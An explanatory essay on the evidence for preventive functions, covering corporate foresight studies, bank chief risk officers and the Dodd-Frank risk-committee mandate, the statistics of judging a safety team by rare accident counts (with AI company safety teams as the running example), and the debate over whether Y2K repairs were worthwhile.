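The third workshop came closest to measuring a decision. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but the test counts 351 pairs of answers as separate cases even though they came from only 27 people.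 The experts were not accountable for their advice, and Phadnis and colleagues don't report what the agencies went on to build.

### Do companies with better foresight earn more?

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, examined profits rather than decisions. In 2008 they invited 467 European multinationals to fill in a questionnaire, and 83 gave usable answers. Seven years later they could find profit figures for 70 of these companies and stock-market values for 42.

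The "future preparedness" measure compared how much foresight a company needed with how much it had. Ten questions rated how complex and how changeable the company's surroundings were, each on a four-level scale, and the higher rating set its need. Another 35 questions covered how the company noticed changes, interpreted them and tried out responses. The weakest of those three areas set its level of foresight. Companies whose level matched their need counted as "vigilant".

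| Group in 2008 | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% |
| Neurotic | Higher | about 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | about 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower | about 9% |

The vigilant companies also grew 75% in market value on average, compared with 25% for the whole sample. They made up 63% of the companies in the top fifth of their industry for profitability, but only 24% of those in the bottom fifth. Companies with more foresight than they needed did about as badly as those with too little.

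Rohrbeck and Kum call this "strong evidence" of a positive impact, and Aarhus University's headline, *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, makes a stronger claim. But Rohrbeck and Kum didn't run significance tests. They treated any difference above 15% as significant, although a fifth of the 70 companies is only 14, and in a group that size three companies could make that much difference. The gap between 63% and 24% might well pass a significance test, but smaller gaps might not.

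Rohrbeck and Kum checked for a selection effect by comparing companies' preparedness with their profitability in 2008. The most profitable companies were less prepared than the least profitable, which counts against the idea that well-run companies were simply better at both. But companies tend to recover from an unusually bad year whatever they do, and 2008 was a year of financial crisis. If the vigilant companies were doing badly then, many would have improved their ranking anyway, although this can explain a recovery to the average but not a lead over everyone else.

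Missing companies may explain some of the vigilant companies' lead. About 30 of the 83 companies were vigilant in 2008, but the percentages in the comparison of rankings over time imply that it includes only 20 of them. If the others did badly, the comparison overstates the lead. Rohrbeck and Kum also did not control for research spending, earlier performance or ownership, and they recommend larger samples that would allow them to do so.

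Like the research on formal planning, the study measured company-wide habits, such as whether every employee was responsible for noticing early signs of change, rather than the work of a separate team.

### What a foresight team can take credit for

One might expect changed beliefs to be documented more often than changed decisions, and changed decisions more often than better results. The evidence supports the first expectation, since the experiments all measured beliefs or recommendations. Their findings on confidence conflict, but the workshops give fairly good reason to think that scenarios can change what experts advise.

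There is more quantitative evidence that scenario and foresight work improves company results than that it changes decisions, although that evidence is weak. Besides Rohrbeck and Kum's study, a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. Neither study shows which decisions, if any, produced the profits, and Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may simply be more likely to use scenario planning.

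The evidence on real company decisions is mainly anecdotal. Shell is the most detailed case, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* adds others, including a scenario that persuaded managers to invest in retail locations. These cases show that scenarios can change decisions, but not how often they do. People also tend to retell the cases where the team was right and the managers listened. The closest thing to a rate is Wack's estimate that at most a third of Shell's decision centres acted on a warning that turned out to be correct.

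## Do chief risk officers make banks safer?

Banks provide better statistics on internal units than oil companies do. A bank's chief risk officer monitors risks across the whole bank, from bad loans to traders' bets. The job is preventive, so success means harms that don't happen. Of the largest American banks, 40% had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all did by 2008. Bank share prices also have good and bad days every year, so researchers can look for an effect without waiting for banks to collapse.

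The results seem to conflict. Banks with stronger risk functions lost less on their worst days. But banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex contracts that many people blame for the financial crisis of 2007–08. And a law that forced banks to add risk committees and risk officers led to no detectable improvement.

### Measuring a bank's bad days

Tail risk is exposure to rare, very large losses. Nobody can observe this exposure directly, so Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, estimated it from share prices. They took the daily returns on a bank's shares over a year, picked the worst 5% of days, and averaged them:

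tail risk = −(average return on the worst 5% of days)

A year has about 250 trading days, so the average covers 12 or 13 of them. In the sample, the average was −4.7%. Reversing the sign gives a tail risk of 0.047, so a higher number means a riskier bank.

This measure is available for every listed bank in every year. It comes from the market rather than from the bank's own managers, so it avoids the common-source bias that inflates the results of many of the planning studies.

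The main weakness of the tail risk measure is that it describes ordinary bad days better than the sort of loss that destroys a bank, because it uses the worst 5% of days in every year, even a calm one. A bank can hold many dangerous mortgages and still have a low tail risk until house prices fall, because investors haven't noticed the danger. Share prices also leave out losses that fall on taxpayers, and investors who expect a government rescue may not sell as quickly.

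### Stronger risk functions went with smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009.

The score combines six facts, mostly from company filings. Four are about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer had executive rank and was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Ellul and Yerramilli used pay as a sign of power. The other two are about the board committee that oversaw risk: whether at least one independent member had finance experience, and whether it met more often than average.

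They combined these six facts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. This meant they didn't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights depend on how the facts vary together, not on how much each one contributes to safety.

The pay figures are also rough, because companies must disclose pay only for their top five executives. The chief risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli used an estimate, usually just below the pay of the fifth-highest earner. They argue that the true figure was often lower, which would make a link between the score and risk harder to find.

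In the raw data, banks with above-median scores had significantly lower tail risk than the rest, but the correlation between a bank's score and its tail risk the following year was not statistically significant. It became significant when Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for differences such as size, capital and loan quality. These adjustments matter because big banks tended to have stronger risk functions, and the very biggest also had higher tail risk.

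After the adjustments, a score one standard deviation higher went with 5.4% lower tail risk the next year. For an average bank, that would reduce the loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.4%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the same increase in score went with 13.2% lower tail risk, which would reduce the loss to about 4.1%.

They also found that banks with strong risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Adding ten investment banks to the sample, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, did not change the result for tail risk.

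Ellul and Yerramilli found better outcomes at banks with higher scores, but they didn't identify the decisions that led to them. One possible explanation is that strong risk officers kept their banks away from risky mortgage securities. Banks with higher scores did hold fewer of these in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the largest banks holding disproportionately many.

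### Could cautious banks explain the result?

As with safety teams, a selection effect could work in either direction, because both cautious banks and banks that plan to take big risks may hire stronger risk officers.

Ellul and Yerramilli used Russia's 1998 financial crisis to test whether banks hired risk officers because they needed them. If so, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions most afterwards. Instead, those banks had weaker risk functions than other banks from 1999 to 2009 and didn't catch up.

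This suggests that banks' attitudes to risk persist, which complicates any comparison between banks. A cautious culture could produce both a strong risk officer and small losses. Comparing each bank with itself over time avoids this problem, because whatever stays constant at a bank, including its culture, cancels out. That makes the 13.2% figure more persuasive than the 5.4% one.

But a bank's appetite for risk can also change. A new chief executive might sell the riskiest assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the officer would then get credit for the chief executive's decision.

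To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for an instrument, which is something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without affecting its later risk in any other way. They used the average increase in the scores of other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. Banks tend to do what their peers do, so this increase helps to predict a bank's own score, but it doesn't depend on a change in attitude among that bank's own managers. The part of the score predicted by this increase was still associated with lower tail risk from 2001 to 2010.

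The weak point is the assumption that a bank's peers affect its risk only through its risk function. Banks of similar size face similar regulators and enter similar markets. In 1999, midway through this period, Congress lifted some restrictions on what banks could do, which may have changed the risks of similar banks in similar ways.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tested for reverse causation, in which past losses determine how strong the risk function is today. They added each bank's tail risk from the previous two years to their model, and the link remained. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but conceded that those changes were very difficult to separate from the effect of the risk function.

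Their study gives less support to any particular reform than its title might suggest. When they replaced the score with the officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither had a significant link to tail risk within the same bank over time. In the crisis years, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight rather than with higher relative pay for the officer. The study supports the combination of controls that the score measures, so a bank couldn't infer from it that raising the risk officer's pay alone would make it safer.

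### Risk officers who favoured more risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) is much less favorable to chief risk officers. It found that banks' holdings of new derivatives rose after they appointed chief risk officers. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017) says the study covered the 157 largest American banks.

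Many of the appointments followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. In a talk that UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015) summarises, Dobbin argued that risk officers took their banks to the edge of what was safe. This contrasts with earlier work by sociologists, who had found that compliance experts often exaggerate the danger of government sanctions because this makes their own jobs more important. That finding would suggest that risk officers make banks too careful.

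One explanation is the officers' professional agenda. According to Dobbin and his co-authors, risk experts came to banks to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit earned for each unit of risk. Maximising this ratio can mean taking more risk. Suppose a bank's portfolio earns $100 million a year and could lose $200 million in a bad year. A trader proposes to replace it with derivatives that would earn $300 million and could lose $500 million. The profit per dollar at risk rises from 50 to 60 cents, so an officer who maximises this ratio will approve, even though the possible loss is two and a half times as large.

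Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers "rebranded themselves" and tried to raise profits by shrinking their banks' financial cushions. They saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the allowable limits, so limits meant as maximums became closer to targets.

The other explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad. Pernell and her co-authors applied this idea from psychology to organisations. When a bank appoints a senior executive to guard against risk, the managers of its trading desks may feel that someone else is handling the problem and police their own behaviour less. An AI company's engineers might likewise test their own work less carefully once a safety team does it for them.

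The bank should change what it asks risk officers to achieve if their agenda is the problem, but keep traders responsible for their own risks if the problem is moral licensing. Both explanations predict that derivatives will rise after the appointment, so the rise alone doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart would require evidence of who pushed for the trades, such as minutes in which the risk officer argued for derivatives, or records showing that the trading desks had loosened their own checks.

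It's also possible that the risk officers caused little of the increase. A bank that plans to expand its derivatives business has good reason to hire a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions. Something similar may happen outside banking. Risk.net's *CROs mean more debt, says study* suggests that appointing a chief risk officer might be a sign of weakness. It describes an analysis by Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg of 26 American companies that had announced such an appointment.

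*The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier version of the argument, also emphasised the influence of other powerful groups, and its subtitle names chief executives and fund managers. If those executives and managers wanted more derivatives, the bank might have bought them whoever its risk officer was.

### The law that made banks add risk committees and officers

The best way to avoid a selection effect is to study banks whose risk oversight was set by law. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board committee devoted to risk, with an independent chair and at least four meetings a year. Under the rules that followed, those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported directly to the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015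 to comply.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the law as a natural experiment. They followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, for a total of 980 bank-years (one bank observed for one year). Their main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns. They also measured tail risk, using Ellul and Yerramilli's definition.

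They first used a difference-in-differences design to compare banks that had to create a risk committee with banks that already had one. Of the 52 banks above $10 billion in both 2010 and 2014, 38 already had a committee when the law passed and 14 had to create one.

| Average daily volatility | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 banks that had to create a committee | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
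| 38 banks that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |

Someone who looked only at the 14 banks would conclude that risk committees had cut volatility by about a third. But volatility fell even further at the banks that didn't have to change anything. The estimated effect of the new committees is the difference between the two changes:

−0.9 − (−1.3) = +0.4 points

Volatility fell 0.4 points less at the banks that had to create a committee, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap shrank to about 0.1 points after Balasubramanyan and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the banks.

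Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests and trading restrictions. Both groups of banks faced these rules, so their effects should cancel out if the rules affected both groups equally. The design also assumes that volatility in the two groups would have changed in parallel if no bank had created a committee.

The financial crisis makes that assumption doubtful. Volatility rose more in 2008 and 2009 at the banks that already had committees or officers, so it had further to fall once the crisis ended. This matters most for the result on risk officers. Only four banks above $50 billion had to appoint one, while 19 already had one. After the appointments, volatility at the four rose by 0.4 points relative to the 19, or 23% of the typical level, which was significant at the 1% level. But when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the estimate changed to −0.1 points and was no longer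 significant. The apparent increase in risk probably arose because volatility at the 19 banks had been unusually high during the crisis and then fell.

With only four banks, one bank's unusual year can also change the result. The law may not have forced all four to act, either. The Dodd-Frank Act did not itself require a risk officer. The Federal Reserve proposed that requirement in December 2011 and finalised it in March 2014, so a bank that hired an officer in 2011 may have done so for other reasons.

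Balasubramanyan and colleagues also report strong evidence that risk fell in general after Dodd-Frank. In their comparison of banks with and without committees, volatility fell by about 1.1 points, but by only about 0.2 points when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Most of the drop therefore came from the end of the crisis, which would have happened without the law.

### Comparing banks on either side of the line

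Their other method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just below and just above the cut-off. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger one had to have a risk committee. If committees make banks safer, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. A gradual change in risk with size wouldn't be evidence of this, because larger banks differ from smaller ones in many ways.

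Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no such drop. But too few banks were close to the line, so they had to include all those between $3 billion and $17 billion, despite the large differences in size. They also left out banks below the line that had voluntarily set up a committee, and had only 69 to 75 bank-years of data. For committees that met the law's formal requirements, their estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with a one-third reduction in volatility.

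The method assumes that banks can't choose which side of the $10 billion line they are on, but a bank can sell assets or delay an acquisition to stay below it. One of the 53 banks above the line in 2010 had dropped below it by 2014, though not necessarily to avoid the rule.

The comparison was impossible at $50 billion because only two suitable banks had between $30 billion and $50 billion in assets, and only one had between $50 billion and $70 billion. According to the paper's summary, neither committees nor officers affected risk near the thresholds, but the evidence on officers comes entirely from the four banks in the difference-in-differences comparison.

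One result in the paper by Balasubramanyan and colleagues is more favourable to committees than their conclusion suggests. They also used the rating firm Moody's estimate of the probability that a bank would default within a year, which averaged 0.60%. At banks that had to create a committee that met the formal requirements, this probability fell by 0.22 percentage points relative to the comparison group. They conclude that the effect disappears without the crisis years, but their results without those years include a significant fall of 0.235 points for banks that had to create any risk committee.

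This may still be chance, since they tested several measures of risk in several ways. Their revised version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (*Journal of Banking & Finance*, 2024), again found no evidence that committees or officers had a causal effect. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports that they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%.

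Of the 120 versions of the analysis, about four gave statistically significant results in favour of the mandate and 17 gave significant results against it. If the mandate had no effect and the significance threshold was the usual 5%, chance would produce about three of each. But the versions reuse the same few banks, so the 17 results are not separate pieces of evidence and may all reflect the same quirk.

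### Why the studies disagree

The small number of banks may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2019 paper, tail risk at banks that had to create a compliant committee changed by −0.003 relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.011 to 0.005. Average tail risk was 0.049, so the effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 23% to an increase of about 11%. Ellul and Yerramilli's estimated reductions, 5.4% and 13.2%, both fall within that range. For banks that had to create any committee, compliant or not, the range runs from about 8% lower to 24% higher, which includes the 5.4% reduction but not the 13.2% one. The mandate clearly had no large benefit, but it may have had a modest one.

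The studies also differ in what they measured and how they defined a chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk function was, while the Dodd-Frank study measured whether the bank had one. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer who was responsible for the whole bank, and by that definition every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with the word "risk" in their title. Some of the four banks that had to appoint a risk officer may therefore already have had someone doing much of the job under another title, in which case the law changed little at those banks.

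Officers with the same title can do different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes banks where the risk function aimed to be an influential adviser on major decisions, and others where it tried to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy that year. That loss shows that having both is not enough to prevent a serious failure, though it doesn't prove that they were useless.

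Other studies suggest that risk managers' power matters more than their presence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study that found fewer defaults at mortgage lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers. All of this evidence is correlational, though, and the banks and lenders chose how much power to give their risk managers.

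Ellul and Yerramilli's results don't cleanly separate the strength of a bank's risk management from the presence of a risk officer either. Having a risk officer is one of the six parts of their score, and most of the banks had none in 1994. Some of the increase in scores over time therefore came from banks appointing their first officer.

Another possible explanation is that risk functions help only when banks want them. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, a later study in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, found that banks did not become less risky when Dodd-Frank forced them to create a risk committee. Banks that had created one voluntarily had lower tail risk, especially if its members had expertise in risk, but they also had higher overall volatility.

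This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but not that willingness makes a committee work. The banks that set one up early may have been those with the most to gain from it, such as large banks with complicated businesses. Their boards may also have been growing more cautious anyway. A bank that decided against a committee might have been right that it didn't need one.

The same study includes interviews with the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks. They described active committees that questioned management and dealt directly with the chief risk officer, though chairs have an obvious reason to describe their own committees this way. They also estimated that their committees spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters. This suggests that a mandate could weaken a committee by leading it to spend its time satisfying the regulator instead of looking for dangers.

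Ellul and Yerramilli's results must differ from those of Pernell and her co-authors for another reason, because both teams studied voluntary appointments at large American banks between 1995 and 2010. The main reason is probably that they measured different outcomes. A bank can hold more derivatives without being more exposed to large losses, since some derivatives work like insurance. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had slightly lower tail risk. So risk officers may have both encouraged the use of derivatives and reduced losses on bad days. Or they may have done neither, and growing banks may have hired risk officers and bought derivatives for the same reasons.

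The data can't show whether a strong risk function would help a bank that doesn't want one. Dodd-Frank required the risk officer to report directly to the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether officers did, and recorded only whether each bank had a risk officer. To test whether strength matters, a researcher would need to compare banks required to give their risk officer real independence with similar banks that weren't. James Lam, a former chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that he had sought a written rule of this kind there. It would bar the chief executive from hiring or firing the risk officer, or changing the officer's pay, without the committee's approval.

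## Why do accident counts say so little about a preventive team?

Researchers who study bank risk officers can use share prices, which change every trading day. An AI company's safety team has no comparable daily measure of the disasters it exists to prevent, so people tend to judge it by whether a disaster has happened. That is very weak evidence, because serious accidents are so rare that chance affects the count far more than the team plausibly could. Several biases would also distort any comparison of accident counts, even with far more data.

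### How much risk a clean record allows

Suppose six companies have each had a safety team for five years, and none has had a serious accident. The observed accident rate over those 30 organisation-years (six companies times five years) is zero, but the true risk may be well above zero.

If each company's risk is p per year, the chance that a single year passes quietly is 1 − p, and the chance that all 30 do is (1 − p)³⁰. That comes to 55% for a yearly risk of 2%, 21% for a risk of 5%, and 4% for a risk of 10%. Statisticians conventionally reject a risk if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest risk that survives this test solves the equation

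(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three. For 30 organisation-years it gives 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%. So the six companies could each face a risk of nearly 10% a year, which would mean about three accidents among them in the next five years. They would need 300 clean organisation-years to show that the risk is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

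The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on risk, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people comparing two options may mix it with other methods and get incoherent results. Suppose one company has had no accidents in 30 years and another has had one over the same period. Applying the rule to the first gives a risk of 10% a year, while dividing accidents by years for the second gives 3.3%, so the company that had the accident looks three times safer.

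A Bayesian analysis can give a best guess by starting from a prior, which states how likely each level of risk seemed before the data were collected, and updating it. But when the data contain no accidents, the answer depends heavily on the prior. After 30 years without an accident, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average risks of 3.1% and 1.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using all the information available instead of assuming ignorance. For an AI company, that could include test results and the record of similar technologies, though people will disagree about which technologies are similar.

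### How many years a fair comparison would need

Suppose a safety team halves the yearly risk of a serious accident, from 2% to 1%. To detect this reduction, a researcher could compare organisations that have a safety team with otherwise identical ones that don't.

Researchers usually want the result to be significant at the 5% level, which means that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the team had no effect. They also want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. The first requirement means that the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The number of organisation-years needed in each group is then

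n = 2.8² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The study therefore needs about 2,300 organisation-years with a team and as many without. Researchers would expect 23 accidents in the first group and 46 in the second. By comparison, Balasubramanyan and colleagues used 980 bank-years in total to study the Dodd-Frank Act, and they could use share prices from every one.

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Even with ten companies, five of which had teams, the study would take 460 years. After ten years, it would have 50 organisation-years in each group. If the teams halved the risk of an accident, there would by then be about a 47% chance that the companies with teams had had fewer accidents than the others, a 35% chance that both groups had had the same number (usually none), and an 18% chance that the companies with teams had had more.

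The formula also overstates how much evidence this industry can provide. It treats every organisation-year as independent, but a company's safety in one year resembles its safety in the next, and companies that use similar methods may share the same flaw. The technology would also change radically during the study.

More frequent events are much easier to study. If the team lowers a yearly risk from 20% to 10%, the same formula gives about 200 organisation-years per group. This is one reason safety researchers study precursors, which are lesser events, such as near misses, that share part of the causal path of a serious accident.

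### What a quiet year should do to your opinion

A board doesn't need statistical significance to make a decision. It could start with an opinion about the team and revise it each year, but a year without accidents justifies only a tiny revision.

Suppose the directors think it equally likely that the team has cut the risk to 1% and that it has done nothing, leaving the risk at 2%. A quiet year has a probability of 99% in the first case and 98% in the second. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply their odds by the ratio of the two:

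0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.01

Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same factor.

| Quiet years | Factor in favour of "1% risk" | Probability of "1% risk", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 30 | 1.36 | 57.6% |
| 100 | 2.76 | 73% |
| 300 | 21 | 95% |

After a decade without an accident, the directors should be only slightly more confident in the team than when they hired it. An accident would be stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely at a 2% risk as at 1%. It would halve the odds that the team had cut the risk to 1%, cancelling the evidence from about 68 years without an accident. But there would still be a one-in-three chance that the team had cut the risk, so firing everyone on that evidence alone would be rash.

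Years without an accident are more useful for ruling out large risks. Ten such years in a row are 2.6 times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as they are if it is 10%, and 30 are 17 times as likely. A company can therefore learn fairly soon that its risk isn't very high, but it can't tell from the same record whether its safety team is the reason.

### Biases that more data would not cure

All these calculations assume that organisations with and without a team are otherwise alike, which is rarely true. A bigger sample doesn't remove the resulting bias, so it only makes researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

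Companies often set up safety teams after an accident, as the US Navy did with its SUBSAFE programme after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. This makes even a useless team look effective. Imagine 1,000 companies that each have a 10% risk of an accident every year, whatever they do. In the first year, about 100 have an accident and set up safety teams. In the second year, only about ten of those 100 have another, a fall of 90%. Meanwhile, accidents at the other 900 companies rise from zero to about 90. A researcher who carelessly applied a difference-in-differences analysis would conclude that the teams had greatly reduced accidents.

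A group selected for an unusually bad result tends to do better next time, because part of the bad result was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some companies are more dangerous than others, so their accident rates don't fall all the way to the average. A fairer study would compare companies that founded a team after an accident with companies that had a similar accident and didn't.

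The selection effect can also hide a team's benefits. Suppose risky companies would have a 4% chance of an accident each year without a safety team, and they all hire teams that halve it to 2%. Safer companies have a 1% chance and don't hire teams. The teams have prevented half the accidents at the companies that hired them, but those companies still have accidents twice as often as the rest. With 2,300 organisation-years in each group, a researcher would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and could wrongly conclude that safety teams double the risk.

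Detection bias also distorts accident counts, because a good team finds incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a company has 100 security incidents a year but notices only 20. A new team reduces the true number to 60 and notices 45 of them. Incidents have fallen by 40%, but the number in the annual report has more than doubled. Paying bonuses for a low count would encourage the team to stop looking. Detection bias matters less for disasters that nobody could miss, but those are too rare for their count to show much about the team.

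Finally, nobody can count the accidents a team has averted. *Ideas From The Void*, from the McCombs School of Business, argues that researchers should study why bad things don't happen in organisations, since the reasons may differ from the reasons they do.

No one can count the accidents a team prevents, so even a good team is easy to cut. If a company disbands a team that was keeping the yearly risk of an accident at 1% instead of 2%, it still has a 90% chance of going the next five years without one (0.98⁵), compared with 95% if it had kept the team (0.99⁵). The executive who made the cut will probably have saved money and been promoted before anyone has reason to question the decision.

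### Did the Year 2000 repairs prevent a disaster?

People drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of serious disruption after the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people feared that power stations, banks and aircraft would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the cost in the United States at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $500 billion. Hundreds of faults appeared when the date arrived, but none caused serious disruption.

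The Senate committee concluded that the money was well spent. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, reached the same conclusion. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) cites thousands of faults that engineers had found and fixed. A Swedish nuclear plant's computers shut down the reactor when they were set to 1 January 2000 as a test. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control.

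The Australian economist John Quiggin thought most of the money was wasted. He had said so in newspaper columns before 2000, so both men had a reputation to defend. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepted that the repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems, but argued that only a few critical systems needed repairs in advance. He thought most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then fixed it, as they did with other software bugs.

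His main evidence was that countries that prepared much less fared just as well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year, but neither country had a disaster. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* mentions South Korea and Russia as other examples sceptics could cite.

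The Senate committee admitted that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known too little about how much other countries depended on computers, that those countries had done a lot of work in the last two months, that multinational companies had fixed systems wherever they operated, and that backup plans had worked better than expected. Quiggin thought it absurd to suggest that Italy was too backward to be vulnerable. He argued that countries with older computers should, if anything, have had more trouble, because old programs were the ones with two-digit years.

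### What the comparison between countries can show

Italy did make repairs. According to figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center that Thomas quotes, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, while Venezuela spent $100 million and the United States $34 billion. Because the United States had far more computers, the center divided these sums by the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many digital systems each country had. That gives about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Since Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, comparing the two gives better evidence about whether the second half of the American money was necessary than about what would have happened without any repairs.

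Italy also benefited from work done by others. When an American customer made a supplier correct its software, the supplier could sell the corrected version in Milan too. Thomas says that repairs initially cost $1 to $2 per line of code but only a few pennies once automated tools improved, so late starters could catch up cheaply. The effect is like that of a medical trial in which a drug given to one group also protects the other.

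Quiggin replied that if this was true, Australia should have copied Italy and let the Americans pay. That is a good argument for Australia spending less, but it doesn't show that the repairs were useless worldwide. If every country had waited for someone else to pay for the tools and corrected software, there would have been nothing to copy. The two sides disagreed partly because one was considering what would happen if a single country did less, and the other what would happen if every country did.

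The count of failures was also unreliable. On the cooperation center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, including Britain, Germany and Australia, although the Senate committee found that reliable news services had reported many in those countries. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Under-reporting could hide many small failures in countries that did little, but it could hardly hide a national blackout. The comparison is therefore still good evidence that the most frightening forecasts were wrong, at least for countries that made only modest repairs while others made large ones.

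Quiggin also argued that the evidence was clear before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as companies began to process dates in 2000. Quiggin wrote that since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. But by the rule of three, a year without critical failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three. Gartner expected the remaining 65% of failures in 2000, so the expected number for that year could have been as high as 5.6 (3 × 65/35). If Gartner's percentages were right and the failures in 1999 were typical of those to come, this would still have ruled out mass breakdown, but not a few serious failures.

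### Why Y2K got so much money

People may undervalue prevention, yet they spent hundreds of billions of dollars on Y2K. Quiggin attributed this to the incentives of the people who made the decisions. Managers who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing happened, but might lose their jobs or face lawsuits if their companies' computers failed. If they paid for every repair and nothing went wrong, they could always credit their own foresight.

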